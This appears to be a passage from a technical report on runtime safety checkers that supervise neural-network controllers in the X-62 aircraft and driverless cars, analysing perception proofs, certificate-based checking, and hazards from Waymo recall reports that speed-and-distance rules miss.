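| Envelope protection monitor, such as the X-62's safety trips | Limits of the aircraft itself, such as g-force and airspeed | Makes the selector switch to the safety pilot |
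| Safety pilot | Backup for the filter, and hazards that it leaves out | Takes over |

The analysts then took each connection in turn and asked how a command could be dangerous: because it is given, because it is missing, because it comes too early or late, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. For each dangerous case they looked for causes and wrote requirements. For example:

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
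|---|---|---|
| The network commands a turn towards the lead aircraft | Training ignored safety limits | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the filter running |
| The filter passes an unsafe command | The lead aircraft's reported position is wrong | Check that inputs are plausible, and alert the safety pilot if not |
| The filter's command comes too late | The calculation takes longer than its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
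| The filter sends no safe command | Somebody switches it back on when the aircraft is already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The selector receives a wrong speed | The filter sends feet per second and the selector expects knots | Use the same units on both sides |

Mistaking feet per second for knots would turn a command for 500 feet per second, or 296 knots, into one for 500 knots. This could happen even if the network had no fault and the filter's mathematics were correct.

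Most of the requirements concerned the checker. The analysts identified 5 requirements for the network's connection to the filter, 16 for the filter's connection to the selector, and 9 for the selector's connection to the aircraft. These counts depend on how finely the analysts divided each problem, and the requirements were still at an early stage. But the counts are consistent with an architecture in which safety depends on everything downstream of the network.

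The two automatic layers can also conflict. If the filter avoids the lead aircraft with a manoeuvre that exceeds one of the monitor's limits, the monitor disengages the filter along with the network. The filter therefore has to keep the aircraft separated while staying within those limits by some margin. The analysis leaves open how large this margin should be and what rates of missed and false interventions are acceptable.

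Before the detailed analysis, Hobbs and colleagues collected 14 "common cause scenarios", conditions that could lead to one or more of the hazards. They include loss of GPS, loss of communication, icing, a distracted or unconscious pilot, and an attacker who takes control of the aircraft. Loss of GPS is an example of a dependent failure, because the network, the filter and the monitor all receive the same position reports, and an error in those reports can mislead all three at once. The safety pilot sees the instruments too, but can also look out of the window.

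In another scenario, the wingman flies through the lead aircraft's jet wash. A few seconds in this turbulent air may be harmless, but staying in it can cause loss of control. The filter has no model of jet wash, so it could steer the wingman into it while keeping a safe distance from the lead aircraft. In the analysis, the safety pilot is responsible for handling this hazard. An uncrewed wingman would need either a checker that also covers jet wash or a network that can be trusted to avoid it.

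### Fourteen tests against a human pilot

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter of this general kind, called Guardrails, on the X-62. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback. They tested it in 14 scenarios over five flights and published the results in 2026. The doer was a human pilot, although the X-62 can fly under AI control, so the flights are evidence about the checker but not about a neural network paired with a checker.

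The pilot was told to try to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor. In others, the pilot flew towards a geofence, sometimes while descending towards the floor. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside the altitude limits and the geofence every time, and the only violations were the small overshoots of the g-force limit mentioned earlier.

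Several limits together leave the checker less room than any one of them alone. In one test with a limit of 4 g, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it from crossing the geofence. A level turn at a bank angle φ needs a load of 1/cos φ, which is 3.9 g at 75 degrees, so the turn would leave very little for pulling up to stay above the altitude floor. A checker that tested each limit separately could approve a state from which the aircraft cannot satisfy all of them.

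The tests also showed some drawbacks of blending. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and fallback. Guardrails also started to intervene relatively far above the floor. A more abrupt blend would reduce both effects, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control close to the limit. There is no comparable reason to leave a network with partial control, so a designer could make the blend more abrupt.

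In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The simplified model behind Guardrails has no equation for changes in airspeed, and none of the limits applied to airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

Having a pilot deliberately try to exceed the limits is only a partial version of the malicious-doer test, because a network can change its commands many times a second and may have learned in training to exploit the checker's errors.

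### Rules for AI agents in April 2026

The Test Pilot School moved closer to the full arrangement in April 2026 with two parallel programmes on the X-62. In one, HAVE HEAT, AI agents flew the aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights.

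HAVE HOLIDAYS included "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits a user has set, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The same programme installed an agent from an outside supplier. A checker would be most useful in this situation, because the operator may know little about how the agent works. But the Air Force's announcement gives no results for the rules, such as how often an agent approached a limit or whether the rules ever failed to stop one.

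Letting users set the limits also creates a new way for the system to fail. The wingman analysis had already identified a wrongly entered geofence or separation distance as a cause of unsafe commands. If an operator enters a separation of 500 feet instead of 5,000, a checker gives little protection even if it enforces the 500-foot limit perfectly.

### What carries over to other fields

These aircraft had several advantages that a driverless car lacks. Their instruments measured height, speed and attitude directly, and the ground an F-16 must avoid is fixed and mapped. Engineers knew the F-16's limits from decades of flying. The wingman plan allowed flights only in daylight and good visibility, with no other traffic close by and a lead aircraft that followed a planned route. A car's checker has to locate other road users and predict what they will do next.

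Applications that share most of these advantages, such as a survey drone in fenced airspace, can adopt the design with few changes, but the fallback has to suit the vehicle. The FAA VAIL Project notes that light aircraft climb too weakly to rely on the F-16's pull-up, but fly slowly enough to turn tightly. The project's version therefore chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right. Lyons and colleagues expect the timing criterion to stay the same for all aircraft, because the predicted recovery already accounts for how each one flies.

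The method for setting the nuisance threshold should also work outside aviation. For example, a car manufacturer could measure when attentive drivers brake for an obstacle and count any earlier automatic intervention as false. This threshold would be valid only for a checker whose fallback brakes hard enough to avoid the obstacle when it starts that late.

The human pilot is much harder to replace. Auto-GCAS was added to aircraft flown by trained pilots, and nobody lowered the standard of pilot training because of it. Its record shows that a checker can make a good doer safer, but not that a checker can make an unrated doer safe enough. Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, as in the earlier example, and its checker misses one of every 50 failures. There would be an accident every 50,000 hours, which is 2,000 times the example's limit of one in 100 million hours.

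The ranking of the requirements also depends on having a pilot. When Auto-GCAS detects a bad input, it can switch itself off because somebody qualified is usually still flying. A checker that did the same in a driverless car at 30 m/s would leave the unrated planner in sole control. Giving a pilot an off switch is a reasonable safeguard, but giving a network one would be command override. The car's checker needs enough redundant sensors to keep working after one fails, or a fallback that can stop the car without the missing data.

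## What if the checker sees the world through the same network?

Auto-GCAS looks up the terrain in a stored map, but no map shows where a pedestrian is standing, so a car's checker has to get this information from sensors. The most convenient source is the list of objects that the perception network already compiles for the planner.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and a person whose own car has broken down is standing in the lane 80 metres ahead. The network doesn't detect the person. The nearest object on its list is a stationary lorry 200 metres away, so the planner proposes to hold the car's speed. The checker applies a correct distance rule to the same list, calculates that the car needs 75 metres to stop, and approves. It approves about 25 more trajectories in the next 2.7 seconds, before the car hits the person without slowing down.

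A network that supplies the checker's only view of the road is effectively part of the checker, so it must meet ASIL D. Leaving the planner at QM then saves the designer very little work.

Missed objects are a common factor in fatal crashes of automated cars. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier) in its path. The fourth is the Uber crash in Arizona. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

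### A detector that engineers can analyse

The same team proposes giving the checker its own detector, which uses geometry instead of a neural network. Their paper *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves which obstacles such a detector is certain to find. Perception Simplex builds a checker on that proof.

The detector has an easier job than the network. To avoid a collision, the checker needs to know how far away the obstacle's nearest edge is and which stretch of road it blocks. It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is, because the path should avoid anything solid. Overestimating the distance is dangerous because the car may hit the obstacle, whereas underestimating it only makes the car brake early. The researchers therefore limit overestimates to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance.

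The sensor is a rotating lidar with a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction the lasers produce a column of points, starting with the nearest ground. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering works up the column and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next:

α = atan2(Δz, Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height between the two points and Δx is the horizontal distance between them. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a lorry. When the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm marks that point and all the points above it as an obstacle.

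In the core of the proof, two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface and the beams below them hit flat ground. The slope goes from 0° to 90° with one value in between, so at least one of the two changes is 45° or more, far above the threshold. The detector therefore cannot miss a vertical obstacle tall enough for two beams to hit. Further results cover sloping surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in the measured distance. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the two-beam condition to air taxis.

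The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch two of them. The exact minimum height rises in steps, and the researchers draw a straight line above the steps to get a simple rule. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the exact minimum stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's range of 75 metres. A standing person is well inside the guaranteed region, but a tyre lying on the road may not be.

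The guarantee also has conditions:

- Every beam that meets a solid object within range must return a measurable signal. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, and so can surfaces that are transparent or extremely reflective or absorbent.
- The obstacle must be too wide to fit between neighbouring beams, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar therefore cannot cover the first 6.7 metres, and lower sensors have to.

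Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected each one and found no real misses: 153 came from labels that were too large or out of place, and 10 from a vehicle that the detector had found but split in two. If the 7,565 cases were independent, this result would support a miss rate of at most about one in 2,500, with 95% confidence. Many are successive views of the same object, so the test supports only a weaker bound. The proof is stronger evidence than the test, which mainly shows that the proof's conditions can hold on real roads in good weather.

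### The speed limit that follows

The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, a is the braking deceleration and L is the longest delay before the brakes act, the car travels vL before braking and v²/2a while braking. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues print the last term inside the square root, but it is outside in their derivation. With their values, moving it outside changes the result by less than 0.1 m/s.

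In their simulation, the smallest obstacle the car had to avoid was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres tall. The simulated lidar had 32 lasers and was certain to detect this obstacle from about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit on the car's speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The delay seems too short, because the longest computing times they measured for the checker's two stages add up to 0.048 seconds. A delay of that length would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

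They then removed a stationary car from the network's list of objects and ran the simulation from many starting speeds and distances. Below the limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked fully from the start. Above it, the car with the checker crashed more often than the one that braked from the start.

The motorway car needs a longer sensor range. If its lidar has a range of 75 metres, like Waymo's, and it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.05 seconds, it can stop in time from at most 29.7 m/s. At 30 m/s it would hit the person in the lane at about 4 m/s.

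Bad weather lowers the limit. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze the range is 7.5 metres and the limit is 9.2 m/s. In dense fog the range is 75 centimetres, too short for even the lowest beam to reach the ground, so there is no guarantee at any speed.

### What the proof leaves out

Perception Simplex brakes only for obstacles that the network has missed. If the network detects a pedestrian and the planner drives on anyway, the checker does not brake. The researchers defend this with the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic. The checker cannot determine which is worse, so if the network has detected the deer, the checker leaves the choice to the planner.

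This is a reasonable way to guard against missed objects, but it cannot justify rating the planner QM. A malicious doer could list every pedestrian correctly and still drive into them. The designer can fix this by sending the lidar detector's obstacles straight to the distance rule, so that the car brakes for them, including the deer, whether or not the network listed them.

The proof covers stationary obstacles and, by extension, those moving away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the lane. The checker estimates where a moving obstacle could go, but it has no information about an object's class, so it cannot distinguish a pedestrian waiting at the kerb from a post.

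The proof is also limited to the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps filter out noise and group points into objects. A noise filter can remove a real obstacle, so these steps need their own analysis before the whole detector can have a high rating.

### Making the network supply evidence

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, doubt that a checker with simple perception of its own can ever be good enough. They want a checker to be verifiable, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, but argue that a conventional checker can have only two of these properties at once. For example, a checker that brakes when 10% of the lidar points ahead are too close will miss a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10% of them. Lowering the threshold makes the checker brake for falling snow, because lidar beams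 bounce off snowflakes. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The network, or the software around it, must send a "certificate" with each proposal, containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings that show the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the network can choose which readings to send but cannot invent or change them.

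To show that the lane is clear for 75 metres, the certificate must contain lidar points spread across the whole lane. The checker tests three things:

- Every point is at least 75 metres away.
- The points reach both edges of the lane, and the top and bottom of the space that the car will pass through.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit, say 30 centimetres.

Suppose a person half a metre wide is standing 74 metres ahead and the network has missed them. Every beam that hits the person gives a point at 74 metres. A certificate that includes those points fails the distance test, and one that leaves them out fails the gap test because it has a hole half a metre wide. The software can leave out the points from snowflakes, because each of those holes is small. The checker therefore doesn't need to recognise snow, and it rejects the proposal without recognising the person.

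The lidar checker had 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificates. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code meets its specification, and used an automatic prover to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They built three prototypes:

| Prototype | What it caught | What it missed or wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, on a model car with confetti as snow | Plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches, that the software had deliberately filtered out | Can miss very thin or slanting objects, and cannot tell a paper bag from a rock |
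| Camera, on recorded drives | Several wrong lane lines from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system | Rejected lane lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars |
| Camera and lidar, on a model car | A false lane line raised above the floor | Unreliable on steep or uneven roads |

The camera checker tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. It took 0.18 seconds per image on a laptop, which is too slow for a car that plans ten times a second. The combined version also checks that the lines lie on the ground. It was a response to cars that had steered towards concrete barriers, apparently after mistaking a band of sunlight for a lane line.

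These are small demonstrations. The lidar prototype used no neural network, and its signatures were tested only for speed. The checker also accepts some information without evidence. The lidar certificate covers a strip of road whose position comes from the main software, so if that software misjudges a bend, the certificate may prove that the wrong strip is clear. The combined version also relies on the main software to locate the ground. An end-to-end network may have no intermediate result to put in a certificate.

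### Evidence that something is there

The method works differently when the network has to recognise an object rather than show that a space is empty. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies it to three railway signs that look alike but differ in meaning. Each contains a pair of similar shapes, horizontal in the stop sign and at 45° or 90° in the two signs that allow the train to pass. When the network reports a sign, the checker finds the outlines in that part of the image and measures their angle.

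They tested networks of three sizes on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs:

| Network | False detections without checker | False detections with checker | Share of signs found without checker | Share of signs found with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Medium | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Large | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

The checker removed almost all the false detections but also rejected 10 to 15% of the correct ones. It examines only the network's detections, so it cannot catch a sign that the network has missed.

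How much this matters depends on the rule. A missed sign only delays a train that must detect a permissive sign before moving, but it can cause a collision if the train may move unless it detects a stop sign. A designer who uses certificates therefore has to write rules that require positive evidence for proceeding. This is possible for a green traffic light but much harder for a stop sign, since a driver needs no sign to pass through most junctions.

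### Letting the checker use some learned outputs

A checker that uses none of the network's outputs will stop the car too often. For example, a lidar detector with no lane information may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the checker use some of the network's outputs and tries to establish which ones it can use without losing the safety guarantee.

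They draw the driving software as a graph with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Errors can spread along the arrows. The rules depend on how a function connects to the network's obstacle detector, which is the part that the checker guards:

| Type of function | Connection to the network's obstacle detector | May the checker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, such as lane detection | No path of arrows in either direction | Yes |
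| Upstream, such as preparing the sensor data | A path leads from the function to the detector | No, because one error could mislead both the detector and the checker |
| Downstream, such as planning | A path leads from the detector to the function | Not covered, because the link would create a loop that the analysis cannot handle |

In their design, the checker brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther to the side. They tested it in a simulator with an obstacle that the network missed, running each design ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network alone crashed every time, while Perception Simplex and their design always stopped. When it was in an adjacent lane, the network alone completed the route in all ten runs, their design in seven, and Perception Simplex in one.

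The checker can also send the planner the obstacles it has found, so that the planner can propose a new trajectory before the brakes come on. In a separate simulation, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. This link is much easier to justify than one from the planner to the checker, because the checker still tests the new trajectory.

The case for using lane detection is weaker, because the guarantee covers a missed obstacle only when the detected lanes are correct. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lanes to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But engineers develop brakes to a high integrity level, while an unrated network detects the lanes. If that network's output can change the response from full braking to releasing the accelerator, the network needs the same rating as the checker.

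"Independent" also has a narrow meaning here. In the tests, a single end-to-end network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same images and lidar data, so the two outputs share earlier processing even though neither depends on the other. An error in that processing can hide the pedestrian and shift the lanes at the same time, and the checker then places the pedestrian in the next lane. The researchers barred upstream functions because of the same danger, but here the error reaches the checker through the lanes.

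Their own formulas show how much protection is lost when both outputs are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for the missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. With invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5:

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 82% |
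| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 46% |

The researchers call the extra risk marginal. That is true only if the two errors rarely occur together or the lane error rarely misleads the checker, and they didn't measure how often either happens.

### When two situations look alike

The limit from Wan and colleagues mentioned earlier, ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1, applies to all these designs. Suppose the object in the lane is either a paper bag, which the car can drive over, or a rock. Then ᾱ is the highest acceptable probability of approving "drive on" for a rock, β is the probability of refusing it for a bag, and δ is how well the checker's data distinguish the two.

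The inequality follows from comparing the checker's approval probabilities, which are 1 − β with a bag and at most ᾱ with a rock. The checker can behave differently in the two cases only because its data differ, so these probabilities differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β − ᾱ ≤ δ, which is the same inequality rearranged. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it applies equally to a simple rule and a large neural network.

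A checker that approves at most one rock in 100,000 and refuses at most one bag in 1,000 would need data with δ of at least 0.99899, which means rocks and bags must be almost perfectly distinguishable in that data. But lidar points from a bag and a rock can be nearly the same.

When the network misses a person in the lane, it outputs the same object list as for an empty lane, so a checker that reads only the list cannot tell the two cases apart (δ = 0). If the checker may approve at most 1% of the drives that would hit such a person, it must also refuse to drive at least 99% of the time when the lane is empty, and only different data can lower that figure.

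Taking more measurements helps, but slowly. For a common type of sensor model, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If the limit is 0.05 for one measurement, it is 0.5 for a hundred. At ten measurements a second, a hundred take 10 seconds, and the motorway car travels 300 metres in that time. If the sensor gives identical readings in both situations, more measurements don't help.

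The designer can make the car slow down or switch to the fallback in uncertain situations, and can also prevent the dangerous situation, for instance by fencing the road to keep people off it.

### How far separate sensors go

Separate sensors are a good answer to the failure at the start of this section. A person standing in the lane reflects lidar beams even if a camera network doesn't recognise the person, and a simple program can detect the reflection. The same is true of the truck, the semi-trailer and the crash attenuator, at least in clear weather and at a speed that suits the sensor's range. A designer who wants an unrated planner should include such a detector.

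A separate sensor helps the checker only if the checker can interpret its data. A camera image usually contains enough detail to tell a bag from a rock, but that doesn't help a program that can't extract the detail. Jackson and colleagues point out that cameras are the only way to identify most of the critical features of a road, including lane lines, signs and traffic lights. Current systems rely on neural networks to find these features.

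| Task | What a conventional checker can do | What still depends on learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a solid obstacle | Detect it with lidar, within a proved range | Obstacles that are too low or too thin for the lidar |
| Judge whether an obstacle matters | Treat every obstacle as solid and dangerous | Telling a bag from a rock, or a pedestrian from a post |
| Locate the lane | Test proposed lines against the image and the ground | Finding the lines, especially when they are faded or hidden |
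| Obey a sign or signal | Test whether a reported sign has the right shape | Noticing a sign that nobody has reported |

For the tasks in the right-hand column, a designer could add a second network with its own sensors. It would probably catch some of the first network's mistakes, but it would be just as hard to rate, and the two may make the same errors. A detailed map could supply the lanes and the positions of traffic lights without learned perception, as Auto-GCAS's terrain map does for the ground. The checker would then need a positioning system with a high integrity rating that could locate the car to within a fraction of a lane, and the map would not show roadworks that began that morning or whether a light is red.

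## Which driving hazards lie outside a speed-and-distance envelope?

A distance rule would still let the network cause a lot of harm even if the checker had a complete list of the objects around the car and their exact distances. A car can drive into deep water, ignore a police officer or stop on a railway line without coming too close to anything on the list.

### What the envelope covers

RSS and the braking rules described earlier define a kinematic envelope, which limits only positions, speeds and accelerations. The envelope prevents collisions with objects that the car's sensors have detected, as long as those objects move and the car brakes within the limits that the rules assume.

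Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, propose a simpler second channel that takes over when the main driving software fails. Their examples of hazardous events include driving too close to the vehicle in front and changing into a lane where another vehicle is approaching. A speed-and-distance envelope can cover both. But they found it difficult to derive constraints that cover all the relevant hazards, and they consider it impossible to define every hazard in advance. The main driving software therefore has to handle any hazard the constraints omit.

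Most of the documented cases come from Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. These reports are the company's own account and don't describe what its onboard checker did, so we can only infer whether a distance rule would have helped.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the arm was still out.

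NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes Waymo cars' passing of stopped school buses to a software update. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In September it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this version, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus, and moved the car on to clear the way. In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on October 17. Waymo corrected the software in November and recalled all 3,067 affected cars in December.

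The recall report adds that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained "fully functional" while the cars passed the buses. Waymo cites this as a reason to consider the risk limited. This fact also suggests that a distance checker would not have prevented the events, because if the road beside the bus was clear, the car could pass without breaking any distance rule.

A similar event in January 2026, after the correction, had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, NTSB, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also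 passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A distance checker would probably have approved this manoeuvre too.

### Closed lanes and police directions

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes several times in 2026, both before and after a recall meant to stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. For the autumn, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarizes the later recall documents, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), a Fortune article from November, covers California's response.

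| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars and starts to update their software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
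| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 20 | Waymo announces another recall, which covers 4,488 cars |

On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Shortly afterwards, another car tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. The bar applies until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo told Fortune that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

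Waymo says that in the May entries the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A distance checker would have corrected neither fault. It can prevent a car from hitting a cone, but it treats a gap wide enough to drive through as a clear path. Inside the closure, the checker would have braked for a parked roller or a worker in the lane, which would have made the entry less dangerous but not prevented it. Passing the patrol vehicles on an empty shoulder would also have satisfied a distance rule.

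Waymo's other recall in November concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes this as a problem with handling manually controlled intersections. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed it before filing the recall. An officer can signal a car to stay out of an empty intersection, but a distance rule would not make the car brake because nothing is in its way.

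### Water, holes and railway crossings

A distance rule treats the road between the car and the nearest obstacle as drivable. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

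Perception had therefore worked at least partly, and the mistake was in the response. A distance rule would not have corrected it, because a sheet of water is not an obstacle the car must stop short of. The recall report warns that driving into such water can cause a loss of control, and the car may then be unable to brake or steer as the rule assumes.

A hole can be hard to detect. Suppose a lidar is 2 metres above the road, and a trench 1 metre wide crosses the lane 75 metres ahead. A beam that just clears the near edge drops less than 3 centimetres before it reaches the far wall, so the trench looks almost the same as flat road. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so it would already have to start braking.

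Railway crossings are a problem because trains are fast and cannot stop for a car. Suppose a car moving at 5 m/s must travel 15 metres to clear the tracks, which takes 3 seconds. A train at 30 m/s covers the lidar's 75-metre range in 2.5 seconds, so the car could enter with no train in range and still be on the tracks when one arrives. A checker therefore cannot make the crossing safe with its own lidar alone. It also needs the state of the warning lights or a signal from the railway.

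### People hidden from view

The school-bus law protects children whom an approaching driver cannot see, such as a child who has just got off and walks out from in front of the bus. Waymo's report mentions no child in this position, but hitting one is the obvious danger of passing a stopped school bus, and working sensors cannot prevent it if the bus blocks their view.

Suppose the car passes the bus at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a child steps out 6 metres ahead. The car travels 5 metres in the half second it takes to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s² over the last metre and hits the child at 9.4 m/s. It complied with the distance rule until the child appeared, and after that no command could have prevented the collision.

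A designer can extend the envelope to hidden pedestrians by having the checker assume that there is a person behind everything that could hide one. If the person could appear 6 metres ahead, the car may travel at no more than 6 m/s (22 km/h) to be able to stop in time. If the distance is 2 metres, the limit falls to 2.7 m/s (10 km/h), and the car would have to pass every row of parked vans at that speed. The designer therefore has to choose a less cautious assumption and accept some risk.

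### After a first impact

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The robotaxi was pulling over at the time.

A distance rule is meant to prevent contact and offers little protection afterwards. Roof sensors may be unable to detect a person underneath the car. A checker that reads only the list of detected objects would then treat the path to the kerb as clear and approve pulling over. It might even command the manoeuvre, because many designers would choose pulling over as the fallback after a crash. This is an inference about distance checkers in general, not an account of Cruise's software.

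The remedy is a separate rule that keeps the brakes on after any impact until a person has confirmed that nobody is under or against the car. The rule needs an impact sensor but no learned perception, so engineers could develop it to a high integrity level. However, a car that has hit a loose piece of tyre also has to wait, possibly in a fast lane. The sensor's threshold is also hard to set, since a gentle contact with a person may produce much the same signal as a pothole.

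### Stopping in the wrong place

A distance checker always accepts standing still as the end of a manoeuvre. Törngren and colleagues point out that stopping can be very risky in some places, such as a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway. They therefore want the backup channel to be able to drive to the side of the road as well as make an emergency stop.

A stationary car can also harm people without being hit, for example by blocking an ambulance. Waymo's feature for not obstructing priority vehicles addresses such hazards. It also caused the school-bus violations, because the software applied it when the car should have stayed where it was. A designer who adds a rule against blocking other vehicles has to specify when the car must stop anyway.

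### Coverage of a conventional checker

The table assumes a checker with conventional inputs: lidar distances, a map, a positioning system and an impact sensor. An empty cell means that no rule using these inputs bounds the hazard, so the learned component must still meet the safety requirement.

| Hazard | Checker rule that bounds it | What the rule depends on, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
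| Hitting a detected vehicle | Keep the safe distance | Measured distances and speeds, assumed braking |
| Entering a planned closure | Stay out of lanes that the map shows as closed | A current map and an accurate position |
| Entering an unplanned closure | | The meaning of cones and signs |
| Passing a stopped school bus | | Recognition of the bus, its lights and its stop arm |
| Disobeying police directions | | The meaning of gestures and of patrol vehicles' movements |
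| Driving into deep water | | The depth of the water |
| Driving into a hole | | Early confirmation that the road surface continues |
| Getting stuck on a railway crossing | Enter only if there is room on the far side | The map, and the distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Being on a crossing when a train comes | | The state of the warning lights, or a signal from the railway |
| Hitting a person who steps out from cover | Slow down near anything that could hide a person | An assumption about where the person could appear |
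| Dragging a person after an impact | Stay still until somebody has checked | A sensor that registers the impact |
| Stopping in a dangerous place | | A judgement about which place is safest |

### Why the crash record looks good anyway

Waymo reports, according to Sataua, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the advantage varied by city, with crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

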